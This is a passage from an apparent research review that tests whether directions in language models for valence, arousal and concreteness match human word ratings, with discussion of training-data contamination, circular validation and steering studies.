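Idiosyncrasy affects a correlation, though response bias doesn't. It made up 16.9% of the variance on average, compared with 32.1% for agreement between models, and was lowest for valence (4.8%) and highest for gender (34.0%). A model's deviations were also related across properties. Its deviations on 13 properties explained 1.7 to 3.4 times as much of its deviations on the remaining property as another model's deviations did.

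### Why a prompted rating is different evidence from a direction

A prompted rating is the whole model's answer to a question about the property. The model can use anything it has learned, including a table of ratings. A projection reflects only one direction at one layer, usually in a text that doesn't mention ratings.

If the training data contained the Brysbaert norms, which rate *justice* at 1.45, the model could learn to answer 1.45 when asked how concrete *justice* is on a scale from 1 to 5. It would need this number only for such questions, so its vector for *justice* in a sentence about a court case could stay the same. A direction built from seed words would then order the words as before. Memorisation would therefore raise the correlation between the model's prompted answers and the human ratings without changing the correlation between the direction and those ratings.

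There is good evidence that a model's prompted ratings of words can differ from how it responds to words in other tasks. In the rating experiment by Chlapanis and colleagues, the best model's correlation with people averaged 0.76. The same models also listed whatever came to mind for 293 abstract nouns, and their answers were sorted into categories such as emotion or word association. The share of answers in each category correlated with people's at 0.37 at most, whereas two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models have much of the relevant information but, when writing freely, don't use it as people do.

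Training on ratings could still change a model's vectors. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a study in which further training on part of the Lancaster norms substantially improved models' ratings, perhaps by reorganising how they represent meaning. A table of ratings that happens to appear among trillions of words of training text would presumably have a much weaker effect. Linear probes are more likely to pick up this effect than seed-word directions, because fitting a probe means searching the vectors for anything that predicts the published ratings. If the prompt asks for a rating, the vectors may even contain the answer the model is about to give. Researchers who fit probes should therefore present words in ordinary sentences.

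A bad prompted rating is also weak evidence against a direction. Gemma may have rated *lemon* 0.01 because it handled the question badly, not because its vectors contain no information about taste.

### Have models memorised the ratings?

Models memorise some published psychological material. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four widely used questionnaires. The models could recall the questions, score the answers, and adjust their own answers to reach a given score. But a norm set should be much harder to memorise than a popular questionnaire, which is short and reproduced on many websites and in many papers. A norm set has thousands of rows, and most of its numbers rarely appear outside the table.

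Among these studies, only Trott directly tested whether word ratings were in a model's training data. Trott applied a published method for detecting such contamination to GPT-4 and found no sign of it. This is reassuring but not conclusive, since Conde and colleagues warn that such methods can miss text that was in the training data.

Ratings published after a model's training data ends provide better evidence. The version of GPT-4 that Trott used has a cutoff of September 2021. In 2023, other researchers published ratings of iconicity, which is how far a word's form resembles its meaning, as in *slurp*. GPT-4's answers correlated with these ratings at 0.63 (Pearson), while two older sets of human ratings correlated with them at only 0.48 and 0.55. GPT-4 can't have learned its answers from the 2023 ratings, but models with later cutoffs may have seen them, so the same test is less useful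 for those models.

In a second study, *Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2024), Trott collected new human ratings for parts of four published data sets to find out how many new raters it takes for their average to match the published ratings better than GPT-4 does. The correlations below are Spearman correlations.

| Property | GPT-4 | Average single rater | Raters needed to beat GPT-4 |
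|---|---|---|---|
| Concreteness | 0.80 | 0.67 | 3 |
| Relatedness of a word's uses in two sentences | 0.80 | 0.78 | 2 |
| Valence | 0.75 | 0.55 | 11 |
| Iconicity | 0.60 | 0.37 | 5–8 |

Trott scored GPT-4 against the published ratings, so contamination could have inflated GPT-4's results for everything except iconicity. Comparing GPT-4 with the averages of the new raters would avoid this problem. But even on iconicity, it took at least five people to beat GPT-4, so a model can match ratings better than several people combined without having seen those ratings.

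Of the 687 metaphors in the metaphor study, 364 had human ratings that weren't online before the models' cutoff. For familiarity, GPT-4o's correlations with people were 0.56 and 0.71 for two groups of English metaphors whose ratings were online, and between 0.60 and 0.77 for four groups of Italian metaphors whose ratings weren't. For imageability, the correlation was 0.37 where the ratings were online and 0.65 where they weren't. The metaphors and languages differ, so this doesn't prove that contamination had no effect, but if the effect were large enough to explain the agreement, correlations should have been higher for the ratings that were online.

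Some results for older tables are also hard to explain by wholesale memorisation. In the 2023 version of the study by Xu and colleagues, GPT-3.5's ratings correlated with the Glasgow ratings at more than 0.90 for valence but at only 0.26 for imageability, though both are in the same table. In Trott's data, valence and arousal correlate at 0.31 in people's ratings but at −0.16 in GPT-4's, whereas a model that had copied the table would have reproduced the human correlation.

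A smaller influence is still possible, especially for common words. Conde and colleagues report that further training on 2,000 human ratings barely improved a model's estimates of English age of acquisition. They think this may be because the model had already seen so much English, or because the ratings were already in its training data.

Researchers could test for memorisation in two more ways. They could search the training data of a fully open model for the published rating tables, and Kriegmair and Wulff included one such model, OLMo 3.1. They could also use Kriegmair and Wulff's data for an indirect test, because the models rated every word on every property, including words with no published rating. For example, the morality norms cover only 751 of the 107,083 words. If memorisation matters, models should agree with each other more about those 751 words than about other nouns of similar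 frequency.

### Directions fitted to related ratings

Unlike contamination, which happens during training, circular validation happens when a researcher builds the direction. It can occur even if the researcher fits the direction to one norm set and tests it on another. For example, the first NRC VAD Lexicon includes all the Warriner words, so a valence probe fitted to the Warriner ratings and tested on the lexicon has already been fitted to valence ratings for many of its test words. To avoid this, the researcher would first have to remove the shared words, along with closely related forms such as *happy* and *happiness*.

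Changing the property doesn't help if the two properties are closely related. Suppose that a direction's projections $p$ correlate with concreteness $y$ at $r_{py}$, and concreteness correlates with imageability $z$ at $r_{yz}$ over the same words. The correlation between the direction and imageability can't then be lower than

$$r_{pz}\ge r_{py}\,r_{yz}-\sqrt{(1-r_{py}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}$$

In the Glasgow Norms, the correlation between concreteness and imageability, $r_{yz}$, is 0.91. If a direction fitted to concreteness has a correlation of 0.80 with the concreteness ratings, its correlation with imageability must be at least 0.73 − 0.25 = 0.48. The expected value is 0.73 if the direction has no connection to imageability beyond concreteness, so reporting 0.73 as a second, independent success would count the same evidence twice.

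### Ratings that come from a language model

Checking a direction against ratings from a language model shows only whether two models' outputs match, or whether one model's outputs are consistent. The same limit applies to an axis fitted to a model's own reports. Researchers may run into this problem if they replace missing human ratings with automatic estimates, which exist for more than 50 languages.

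Trott's results show how checking a direction against a model's ratings can miss a wrong label. In the Glasgow Norms, people's ratings of size and dominance barely correlate (0.09), but GPT-4's correlate at 0.38. A "dominance" direction that mostly represented size would therefore match GPT-4's dominance ratings considerably better than it matched people's. GPT-4 also rated opposites, such as *incline* and *decline*, as more similar than people did.

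Using a different model to produce the ratings removes only some of the shared errors. Chlapanis and colleagues found that when models listed properties freely, models from different companies agreed with each other more than with people. Kriegmair and Wulff found low idiosyncrasy for valence, which suggests that it matters little which model rates valence. The ratings could still be wrong, since all the models could make the same mistake. For gender, where idiosyncrasy was highest, using the same model for the ratings and the direction would be especially misleading.

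Crowd workers can submit model-made ratings without the researcher's knowledge. Conde and colleagues warn that even sites where people click on each answer may no longer be safe, because some apps fill in rating scales automatically. They suggest checking whether a participant's answers correlate more with a popular chatbot's answers than with other participants'.

This check works only if the other participants' average is more accurate than the chatbot. In Trott's valence study, a panel needed 11 people to beat GPT-4 on the Spearman correlation, and no panel size beat it on the Pearson correlation. An honest rater's scores in a panel of ten could therefore correlate more with GPT-4's than with the average of the other nine, and removing such people would make the remaining ratings more like a model's. Sharing a chatbot's errors is a better sign of cheating. For example, a participant and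 the chatbot might both rate the same words higher than an honest panel does.

### What independence has to mean

The ratings arguably can't be independent of a language model. Models learn from text that people wrote, and raters learned the meanings of words partly from similar text, so agreement between them is expected.

But this expectation applies to the model as a whole, not to the single direction being tested. A model may contain plenty of information about pleasantness while the vector that someone calls "pleasantness" represents politeness. Even prompted ratings don't always agree with human ones. According to *To Words and Beyond* (2026), models' unaided predictions of how memorable words and sentences are didn't correlate with human data at all. They generally matched it only after further training on a few hundred examples.

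The errors in the ratings need to be independent of the errors in the direction. Otherwise the same mistake could appear in both and count as a success. The ratings themselves can depend on human culture. If people share the view that *funeral* is unpleasant, a valence direction ought to reflect it.

Researchers can test this. As in the derivation of the noise ceiling, let $y_i^A=t_i+e_i^A$ be the published rating of word $i$, and let $y_i^B=t_i+e_i^B$ be the average from a new panel whose answers no model has seen. A model that has learned only from ordinary text can predict $t_i$ but neither error. If it has memorised the published table, its ratings or projections $p_i$ will also contain some of the first panel's error. Since $p$ can't be related to the new panel's error,

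$$\operatorname{Cov}(p,\;y^A-y^B)=\operatorname{Cov}(p,\;e^A)$$

which is zero if the model hasn't memorised anything.

Suppose that both panels have a reliability of 0.8 and that $p$ correlates with the true values at 0.75. Without memorisation, $p$ should correlate with either panel at 0.75 × √0.8 = 0.67. A correlation of 0.75 with the published ratings and 0.67 with the new ones would point to memorisation. Detecting a difference of this size reliably would take about 500 words. The new panel should also resemble the old one and follow the same instructions, because a real change in people's judgements would produce a similar difference.

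Running the test on both prompted ratings and projections would show whether contamination affects only the model's answers or also the direction. The test can't reveal biases that both panels share, such as neglecting hearing when rating concreteness.

### Less exposed checks

Collecting new ratings is the most straightforward solution. Conde and colleagues estimate that people can give about 1,000 reliable ratings per hour, so 20 ratings for each of 300 words would take about six hours of raters' time in total. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* recommends entirely new test items as the best protection against contamination. Tests of common concepts have to use existing words, but researchers can collect new ratings for those words and write new sentences that bring out their different senses. They should publish the ratings only after testing the model.

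Reaction times provide evidence about words without asking people to rate them. In a lexical-decision task, people press a key to indicate whether a string of letters is a word. They recognise concrete words faster than abstract ones, so words' projections onto a concreteness direction should predict some of the differences in speed. But many other things affect speed, above all word frequency. A direction that represents frequency would pass this check with almost any concept as its label, so the analysis has to control for word frequency and length.

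Semantic-decision tasks are more specific. People might have to decide as quickly as possible whether a word is concrete or abstract. Words near the boundary should take longest, so the prediction concerns a word's distance from the boundary and not its projection as such. One could fit

$$\log T_i=a-b\,\lvert p_i-c\rvert+\text{controls}+\text{error}$$

where $T_i$ is the average response time, $c$ is the boundary between abstract and concrete, and $b$ should be positive. This also tests the middle of the scale, where ratings are least precise. Timed responses are harder to hand over to a chatbot than ratings, but published response times can end up in training data too. Researchers can also train models to predict them. Conde and colleagues report that GPT-4o mini gave useful lexical-decision times after training on 3,000 words. As with ratings, then, the data must come from people.

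Mangiaterra and colleagues used such data to compare human ratings with ratings from GPT models. They took statistical models that predict people's responses from human ratings and substituted the GPT ratings. People had decided under time pressure whether each of 64 metaphors made sense. GPT-4o's familiarity ratings predicted the response times almost as well as human ratings did, and both versions of the statistical model explained about 30% of the variance. One could substitute projections onto a concept direction in the same way.

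The models' ratings did less well at predicting brain responses. Human imageability ratings predicted the strength of an electrical response about 400 milliseconds after people see a metaphor. None of the GPT models' imageability ratings did, even though GPT-4o's correlated with the human ones at 0.65. In a larger analysis that included other properties, human imageability no longer had a significant effect either, so the difference may be partly due to chance. Still, a measure can correlate moderately well with human ratings without predicting what those ratings predict.

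Newly invented words avoid much of the problem, because no text describes what they refer to and no table contains their ratings. People can still judge whether one sounds pleasant or exciting, as they did in the Spanish study of words and invented words. If a valence direction orders new invented words as people do, the agreement can't come from memorised ratings, but it may come from spelling. A model splits an invented word into familiar pieces, so one that resembles *happy* may get a similar vector. People may rely on the same resemblance, so a match would show that the direction extends to unfamiliar strings but not that it represents the meaning of ordinary words. A mismatch would also be hard to interpret, because a direction can represent the pleasantness of what words refer to without representing how pleasant the words sound.

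## Do valence and arousal ratings support claims about emotion directions?

In 2025 and 2026, several teams built emotion directions in language models and compared them with human ratings of valence and arousal. The correlations for valence mostly fall between 0.64 and 0.84, across very different models, methods and texts, while those for arousal range from 0.23 to 0.83. Noise in the ratings can't explain such a wide range for arousal, so the results must depend partly on how researchers built the directions and which words they tested.

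### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and colleagues derived their 171 emotion vectors from stories that Claude wrote on 100 topics. They used activations from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, starting at the 50th token of each story, by which point the emotion should be apparent.

The first principal component of these vectors accounts for 26% of their variance and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounts for 15% and separates serene, reflective states from angry or playful ones. An older study provides human ratings of pleasure and arousal for 45 of the 171 emotions. Across those 45, the first component correlated with pleasure at 0.81 and the second with arousal at 0.66.

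Since the human ratings weren't used to build the vectors or find the components, this is an independent test. But with only 45 emotions, the 95% intervals for the correlations are wide, from 0.68 to 0.89 for valence and from 0.45 to 0.80 for arousal. The intervals overlap, so the test can't establish that Claude represents valence better than arousal. Valence is clearly the first component, but arousal corresponds to a mixture of the second and third, depending on the layer, so labeling it involved more choice.

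The correlations test how the vectors are arranged but can't confirm that each one is labeled correctly. Swapping the labels of two emotions with similar valence and arousal ratings would hardly change the correlations. The two components also leave 59% of the variance unexplained. Much of what distinguishes similarly rated emotions, such as fear and anger, may be in that remainder, which valence and arousal ratings can't test.

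Sofroniew and colleagues don't find the result surprising and treat it as a sanity check. They expect that a simple embedding model would show similar structure when applied to the stories, or even to the emotion words alone. In support of this view, Lyngbaek and colleagues found that valence directions in a sentence-embedding model with only 278 million parameters correlated with human ratings of sentences at 0.64 to 0.70. The match in Claude is therefore good evidence that the two components have the right names, but it doesn't suggest that Claude's representation of emotion is unusually human.

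### Axes tested on 44,728 words

Emotion words are a small and unusual part of the vocabulary, and Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested a much larger part in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*. They started with GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that people labelled as neutral or with any of 27 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the activations of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of each comment with that label, then subtracted the average for neutral comments.

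Next, they asked the model to rate the 27 emotion names for valence and arousal. They used ridge regression to find the combination of principal components that best predicted each set of ratings, then made the two resulting axes perpendicular. The axes correlated with the 27 ratings they were fitted to at 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. These correlations are weak evidence, because such a regression with, for example, ten components and no penalty would reach a correlation of about 0.62 even on random numbers.

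Sun and colleagues then ran the informative test, projecting 44,728 words from the second version of the NRC VAD Lexicon onto the axes. The projections correlated with the human ratings at 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal. These figures come from the best layer for each, layer 6 for valence and layer 7 for arousal, so the human ratings influenced the choice of layer. Both correlations are statistically significant, but with so many words a correlation of 0.01 would be too.

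The valence result agrees well with the one for Claude. Emotion words probably vary more in valence than ordinary words do, and a wider range raises a correlation. If the range formula holds, ratings 1.4 times as spread out for the 45 emotion words as for the large vocabulary would explain the difference between the valence correlations of 0.81 and 0.71. For arousal, the ratings would have to be 3.7 times as spread out to explain the fall from 0.66 to 0.23. The choice of words is therefore unlikely to account for the whole drop in the arousal correlation, although the comparison is rough because the models and methods also differ.

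### Do isolated words carry too little arousal?

Sun and colleagues attribute the low figure to the lack of context. In their view, valence is a fairly stable part of a word's meaning, while arousal depends on the situation, which a single word doesn't specify. *Fire*, for instance, could refer to a campfire or a burning house.

The human raters also saw the words without context, which counts against this explanation. If people couldn't judge arousal from a word alone, their average ratings would be mostly noise. A perfect direction would correlate with the ratings at only 0.23 if their reliability were 0.05, but published reliabilities for arousal ratings of words and characters run from about 0.6 to above 0.9. If we use the lower ceilings for the Warriner norms as a guide, Sun and colleagues' axes reach 74% of the ceiling for valence and 28% for arousal. The NRC ratings have their own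 ceilings, which may be lower for the newer words because only about eight people rated each one, but no plausible ceiling would close the gap.

An older method matched Sun and colleagues' axis on valence and did better on arousal. In 2012, Bestgen and Vincze placed words in a space according to how they occur together in texts, then estimated each word's ratings from those of its 30 nearest neighbours in ANEW. Their estimates correlated with human ratings at 0.71 for valence and 0.56 for arousal. The method gave each word a single position and used no information about any particular situation, so the general pattern of a word's use must contain information about arousal.

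This comparison has limits. Bestgen and Vincze used about a thousand human-rated words, while Sun and colleagues built their axes without human ratings. Estimates from neighbours can also capture curved patterns that a single direction would miss. ANEW was compiled for research on emotion, so its words may vary more in arousal than a general vocabulary. If its arousal ratings were 1.5 times as spread out (an assumed figure), the correlation of 0.56 would correspond to about 0.41 in the larger vocabulary, still well above 0.23.

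### Axes built from rated words

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide a closer comparison in *Emo-H2A*. They wanted to control a robot's face directly from a language model's activations. One of the six models they tested was Llama 3.1 8B, which Sun and colleagues used in its instruction-tuned version. Liu and colleagues worked with the unembedding matrix, which has one vector per token and is used to score possible next tokens. For each property, they took the 50 highest-rated and 50 lowest-rated words in the NRC VAD Lexicon, keeping only words that form a single token. They then subtracted the low group's average vector from the high group's to get the axis.

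They then tested the axes on 300 other words from the lexicon, 100 for each of valence, arousal and dominance. The table shows the Spearman correlations.

| Model | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
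| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

For Llama 3.1 8B, the corresponding Spearman correlations in Sun and colleagues' test were 0.69 for valence and 0.22 for arousal. The valence correlations are similar in the two studies, but the arousal correlation is more than three times as high in the second. Each token has the same unembedding vector in every sentence, so these vectors contain no context. The higher arousal correlation is therefore strong evidence against the idea that arousal is missing from isolated words.

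But 0.79 overstates how well such an axis would order ordinary words. Liu and colleagues grouped the test words by their most salient property, so the arousal words were presumably those that stand out as especially stirring or calm. This widens the range of arousal ratings and leaves few words in the middle, where ordering is hardest. It also favours words whose arousal is stronger than their valence, which makes the two easier to tell apart. If the test words' arousal ratings were twice as spread out as those of the whole vocabulary (again an assumed figure), 0.79 would correspond to about 0.54 across the whole vocabulary. The ratings would need to be nearly six times as spread out for the choice of words alone to explain the difference from 0.22.

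Single-token words are also mostly common ones. Sun and colleagues' list contains many rarer words that the model splits into several tokens. For these, they used the vector of the last token, which may not represent the whole word. This should weaken the results for valence as well as arousal, so it doesn't explain why only the arousal results collapsed.

The remaining difference is supervision. Liu and colleagues used 100 human-rated words per property, so their test is held-out but not independent, and their arousal axis may partly reflect the topics of very stirring and very calm words. Sun and colleagues' method had a harder task, because it had to generalize from 27 emotion names, rated by the model, to the entire vocabulary.

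Those 27 names may be too few to define arousal. Liu and colleagues varied the number of words at each end from 10 to 80 and found that all three axes were unstable with few words and stopped improving at about 50. Arousal is also harder to isolate than valence among Sun and colleagues' emotion vectors. The first principal component reproduced the model's valence ratings at 0.89, but no single component exceeded 0.54 for arousal.

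The model's ratings may have contributed to the problem. Sun and colleagues refitted the axes to human ratings of the same 27 names, which raised the fit for arousal in Llama from 0.87 to 0.95. Across their three models and all layers, the old and new valence axes had cosine similarities above 0.90, but for arousal they report only that the similarities were above 0.65. At 0.65, the axes would be about 49 degrees apart. The 44,728-word test used the axes based on the model's ratings. If the part of the arousal axis that differs from the human-based one is unrelated to human ratings, and activations vary equally in all directions, the human-based axis would reach at most about 0.23 / 0.65 = 0.35 on that test. Better ratings for the 27 emotions would therefore probably help but not solve the problem.

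The choice of words also matters for Liu and colleagues' method. When they rebuilt the axes from Chinese words in the smallest Qwen model, the correlation for valence barely changed, from 0.84 to 0.82, while the correlation for arousal rose from 0.67 to 0.80. The test words may also have changed, so this isn't evidence that Chinese words define arousal better. But it fits the general pattern that arousal results change with the procedure while valence results stay about the same.

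### Does context help?

If the problem were that words appear in isolation, sentences should produce good arousal scores. Lyngbaek and colleagues tested this on two collections of rated English texts, and the results conflict. The last two columns give the raters' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

| Collection | Correlation for valence | Correlation for arousal | Agreement on valence | Agreement on arousal |
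|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmoBank | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Facebook posts | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

On Facebook posts, the arousal direction does as well as the valence direction. On EmoBank, which contains sentences from letters, blogs, newspapers, essays, fiction and travel guides, it does much worse, even though these texts also provide context. The most likely reason is that raters agreed well on the arousal of Facebook posts but poorly on that of EmoBank sentences.

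Noise explains only part of the gap. Suppose that alpha roughly equals the reliability of a single rater and that five people rated each EmoBank sentence. The ceilings would then be about 0.85 for valence and 0.79 for arousal. The valence direction would reach 82% of its ceiling and the arousal direction 53%. All these figures are slightly too high, because Lyngbaek and colleagues built each direction from the same collection they tested it on.

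Context affects what a model represents. Liu and colleagues wrote 200 pairs of short texts in which someone says the same positive words, once sincerely in a good situation and once sarcastically in a bad one. On a scale from −1 to 1, the sarcastic versions scored 0.19 lower for valence in the smallest Qwen model. The valence score for a key positive word, such as *well*, fell by 0.22 and its arousal score rose by 0.08, even though the word and its position were identical.

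Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude's activations on two messages from someone who feels great after taking Tylenol, one mentioning a safe dose of 1,000 mg and the other a dangerous 8,000 mg. Early layers showed no clear difference in emotion. Later layers, which combine the dose with the rest of the message, activated the "terrified" vector more strongly for the dangerous dose. Bare words have no surrounding text to combine, which may be why Sun and colleagues' correlations for them peaked as early as layers 6 and 7.

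Sun and colleagues are therefore right that context changes a word's emotional meaning. But the unembedding axes score well on arousal without context, and the EmoBank results show that context doesn't guarantee good scores. The 0.23 is more likely due to the 27-emotion arousal axis than to the lack of context. Testing an axis like Liu and colleagues' on the full list of 44,728 words, in the same model and at the same layers, would separate the effect of the axis from that of the words.

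### Effects on generated text

Researchers can also steer a model, by adding a direction to its activations as it generates text, and then measure the emotional tone of that text. Sun and colleagues did this with 130 neutral prompts, such as story openings and factual questions. They scored the output with an automatic rater trained on EmoBank, which uses a scale from 1 to 5.

| Steering towards | Change in valence | Change in arousal |
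|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | +0.75 | +0.49 |
| Unpleasant | −0.73 | +0.22 |
| High arousal | negligible | +0.50 |
| Low arousal | negligible | −0.16 |

Steering along the arousal axis changed the text's arousal without changing its valence, so an axis can evidently affect a model's writing in the expected way even if it orders words badly. But steering towards pleasant text raised arousal just as much, and steering towards low arousal hardly calmed the text. Sun and colleagues point out that people find strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant language more stirring than neutral language, so some of this overlap between valence and arousal is to be expected.

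The measurements of arousal are also less trustworthy. The automatic rater was trained on EmoBank, where human annotators agreed least about arousal and dominance. The figures in the table also come from the strongest steering, and many of the same model's outputs were abnormal in other experiments at that strength.

In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) had people judge the model's output instead. They trained classifiers to distinguish joyful comments from angry ones using Llama 3 70B's activations, then used the resulting directions to steer the model when they asked it to write one sentence. Three people who didn't know each sentence's condition rated 80 sentences for valence from 1 to 10. Sentences steered towards joy averaged 7.29, and those steered towards anger averaged 1.08.

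The raters agreed closely, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. However, the angry sentences were barely intelligible, averaging 2.43 out of 10 for coherence, and about 40% of their recognisable words were expletives. The direction clearly affects how pleasant the text is, but its negative end may represent swearing as much as anger. The experiment provides little evidence about arousal, since joy and anger are both fairly high in it.

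### Alignment tests with a few emotions

Choi and Weber's main test compares whole maps of emotions. They gave Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B comments from GoEmotions, asked the models to name the emotion, and kept the activations for comments the models classified correctly. For each pair of emotions, they trained a classifier to tell the two apart and treated its accuracy as a distance. They then used multidimensional scaling, a standard method, to turn the distances into a two-dimensional map.

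They compared this map $X$ with a map $Y$ that places the emotions by their ANEW ratings of valence and arousal. After centring both maps, they chose the rotation or reflection $Q$ and the scale $a$ that brought them closest together, and calculated

$$R^2=1-\frac{\lVert aXQ-Y\rVert^2}{\lVert Y\rVert^2}$$

which is the share of the variation in the human map that the model's map reproduces. To find out what chance would produce, they shuffled the emotion labels 2,000 times. The match was significant in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32, including Mistral's last 14. In Llama 3 70B, it was significant in 34 of 80 layers.

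Neighbouring layers contain similar information, and every layer is compared with the same human map, so these counts don't represent many separate confirmations. ANEW covers only 17 of the 28 categories. Mistral correctly classified enough comments for only 16 of the 28, so its test used at most 16. The prompt listed the emotion names, and the activations were taken when the models were about to answer, so they may partly reflect those names. Using only correctly classified comments probably also made the emotions easier to separate.

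The test also evaluates valence and arousal together, so a map can pass it without containing any information about arousal. Suppose the human valence ratings have twice the standard deviation of the arousal ratings. If a model's map reproduced valence perfectly but replaced arousal with random values of the same spread, $R^2$ would be about $(4/5)^2=0.64$. A significant result is therefore good evidence that the map contains some emotional structure, most likely valence, but weak evidence that it contains arousal.

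In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) separate valence from arousal. They built vectors for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise in three models that process both text and images. They used seven sources: three sets of stories, two collections of photographed faces, artificial portraits and artificial scenes. The first principal component matched human valence ratings fairly consistently across the sources. The second matched arousal ratings well for some sources and poorly for others, among both the texts and the images.

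Each of these correlations uses only six emotions, so it has to exceed about 0.81 before its 95% interval excludes zero. Xing and colleagues also chose the sign of each component to fit the human ratings, so their correlations can't be negative. With signs chosen this way, six pairs of unrelated random numbers would have an average correlation of 0.375.

The six emotions also make valence easy to match, because happiness is the only clearly pleasant one. With invented valences of 1 for happiness, 0 for surprise and −1 for the other four, a component that only separated happiness from the rest would correlate with valence at 0.88.

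Comparing sources is more useful than looking at any single correlation. The emotions and their human ratings were the same for every source, so rating noise and the choice of words can't explain why the match for arousal varied. The variation must have come from the texts and images used to make the vectors. Xing and colleagues confirm with a separate measure that the relations among the six vectors depend more on the source than on which of the three models is used. For instance, disgust was closer to happiness in the vectors from one collection of faces than in those from the other sources.

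### Features in English and Chinese

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, again worked with large vocabularies. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that express a model's activations as a combination of a few features out of thousands. Each feature has its own direction in the model, and researchers hope that each represents one understandable concept. Wu and colleagues searched Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B for features related to 26 emotions, using words that people associate with each emotion, such as *joyful* with *joy*. They did this separately in English and Chinese.

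They then predicted human ratings of 13,915 English and 11,310 Chinese words from these features. Features active for emotion words in both languages predicted the ratings about as well as the complete set did. Features in neither language's emotion set did significantly worse. Predictions were better for valence than for arousal, and better within a language than from one language to the other.

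The features in the shared set were chosen without using any ratings, which makes their success more convincing. But the predictions came from a large collection of decision trees that was fitted to the ratings and can combine thousands of features in complicated ways. The results therefore show that the models contain information about valence and arousal in both languages, but not that either model has a single direction for arousal or that the English and Chinese directions would be the same.

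The lower accuracy for arousal may partly reflect noisier ratings. The cross-language results also rely on different arousal scales, from 1 to 9 in English and from 0 to 4 in Chinese. Wu and colleagues rescaled both to run from 0 to 1, but this can't correct for differences in how the raters understood the ends of the scales.

### Are sentiment directions straight, and do they carry over?

A direction that works only on the kind of text it came from is a poor candidate for valence. Lyngbaek and colleagues checked for this by building a direction from each of three text collections and testing it on all three. The collections were EmoBank, the Facebook posts, and literary texts in English and Danish going back to 1798.

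| Tested on | Direction from literary texts | Direction from EmoBank | Direction from Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary texts | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| EmoBank | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Facebook posts | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

Testing a direction on another collection lowers its score by at most 0.04. A direction derived partly from nineteenth-century Danish hymns orders modern Facebook posts almost as well as one derived from Facebook posts. Features peculiar to one genre are therefore unlikely to explain the result. However, all the directions come from a single embedding model, and Danish and English are related languages.

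Lyngbaek and colleagues also found that valence follows a curve rather than a straight line. The average neutral sentence lies to one side of the line between the average negative and average positive sentences, and the sentences together form a banana-shaped cloud. Choi and Weber found a similar V shape, with neutral near the point and pleasant and unpleasant emotions on separate arms. They describe the bend as modest and consider straight directions a good approximation.

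The bend does little harm to a valence test, because neutral sentences still project to somewhere between negative and positive ones. It may matter more for arousal. In the Warriner norms, arousal rises with valence among clearly pleasant words (a correlation of 0.27) and falls as valence rises among clearly unpleasant ones (−0.29). Neutral items should therefore lie to one side, towards low arousal, in any space that represents both properties. Lyngbaek and colleagues don't identify the second dimension of their banana, but arousal is a natural candidate, and they could test this against EmoBank's arousal ratings.

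A supposed arousal direction might represent how far a word's valence is from neutral, whether positive or negative, instead of arousal itself. Such a direction would match arousal ratings moderately well without distinguishing calm pleasure from excitement. To rule this out, a researcher can control for distance from neutral valence or test the direction on words with similar valence ratings.

### Why valence holds up better than arousal

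The table lists the main correlations. Some are Pearson and others are Spearman, which matters little here because the two differ by at most 0.02 in Sun and colleagues' results.

| Study | Human ratings used to build the direction | Tested on | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | none | 45 emotions | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Sun and colleagues | none | 44,728 words | 0.71 | 0.23 |
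| Bestgen and Vincze | about 1,000 words | words with human ratings | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Liu and colleagues | 100 words per property | 300 words with strong ratings | 0.76–0.84 | 0.65–0.83 |
| Lyngbaek and colleagues, EmoBank | rated sentences | the same collection | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Lyngbaek and colleagues, Facebook | rated posts | the same collection | 0.68 | 0.67 |

Human valence ratings strongly support the claim that language models have a direction that orders words and texts by pleasantness. Researchers can find this direction with or without using human ratings, and it works for emotion names, ordinary vocabulary and sentences. The lowest correlation in the table, 0.68, is well above what chance would produce.

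The arousal results depend on the procedure. Directions score well when researchers define them with many rated words and test them on clearly stirring or calm words, or when the test includes only emotion names. The one direction used to rank a whole vocabulary without being built from human ratings largely failed. Models evidently contain information about arousal, but a good score on emotion names is not enough to show that a direction represents arousal for words in general.

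## Do models have directions for concreteness, imageability and age of acquisition?

After valence, the evidence for a direction is best for concreteness. Researchers have found a concreteness direction in static word embeddings and in several language models, and it agrees well with human judgements. The evidence for imageability is weaker because its ratings are so similar to concreteness ratings. Age of acquisition is the hardest case, since a direction could match those ratings just by representing how common a word is.

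### Early work on word embeddings

Wartena (2022), in *On the Geometry of Concreteness*, searched for a concreteness direction in fastText, a static embedding with 300 entries per word. The English part of the study used 18,307 nouns from the Brysbaert norms. Wartena treated the 6,345 nouns rated above 4 as concrete and the 5,713 rated below 2.7 as abstract. To get the first direction, Wartena subtracted the mean vector of all nouns from the mean of the concrete ones, did the same for the abstract ones, and combined the two results. Three others came from principal component analysis and from two regressions on the ratings. The table compares these three with the first and gives their correlations with the ratings.

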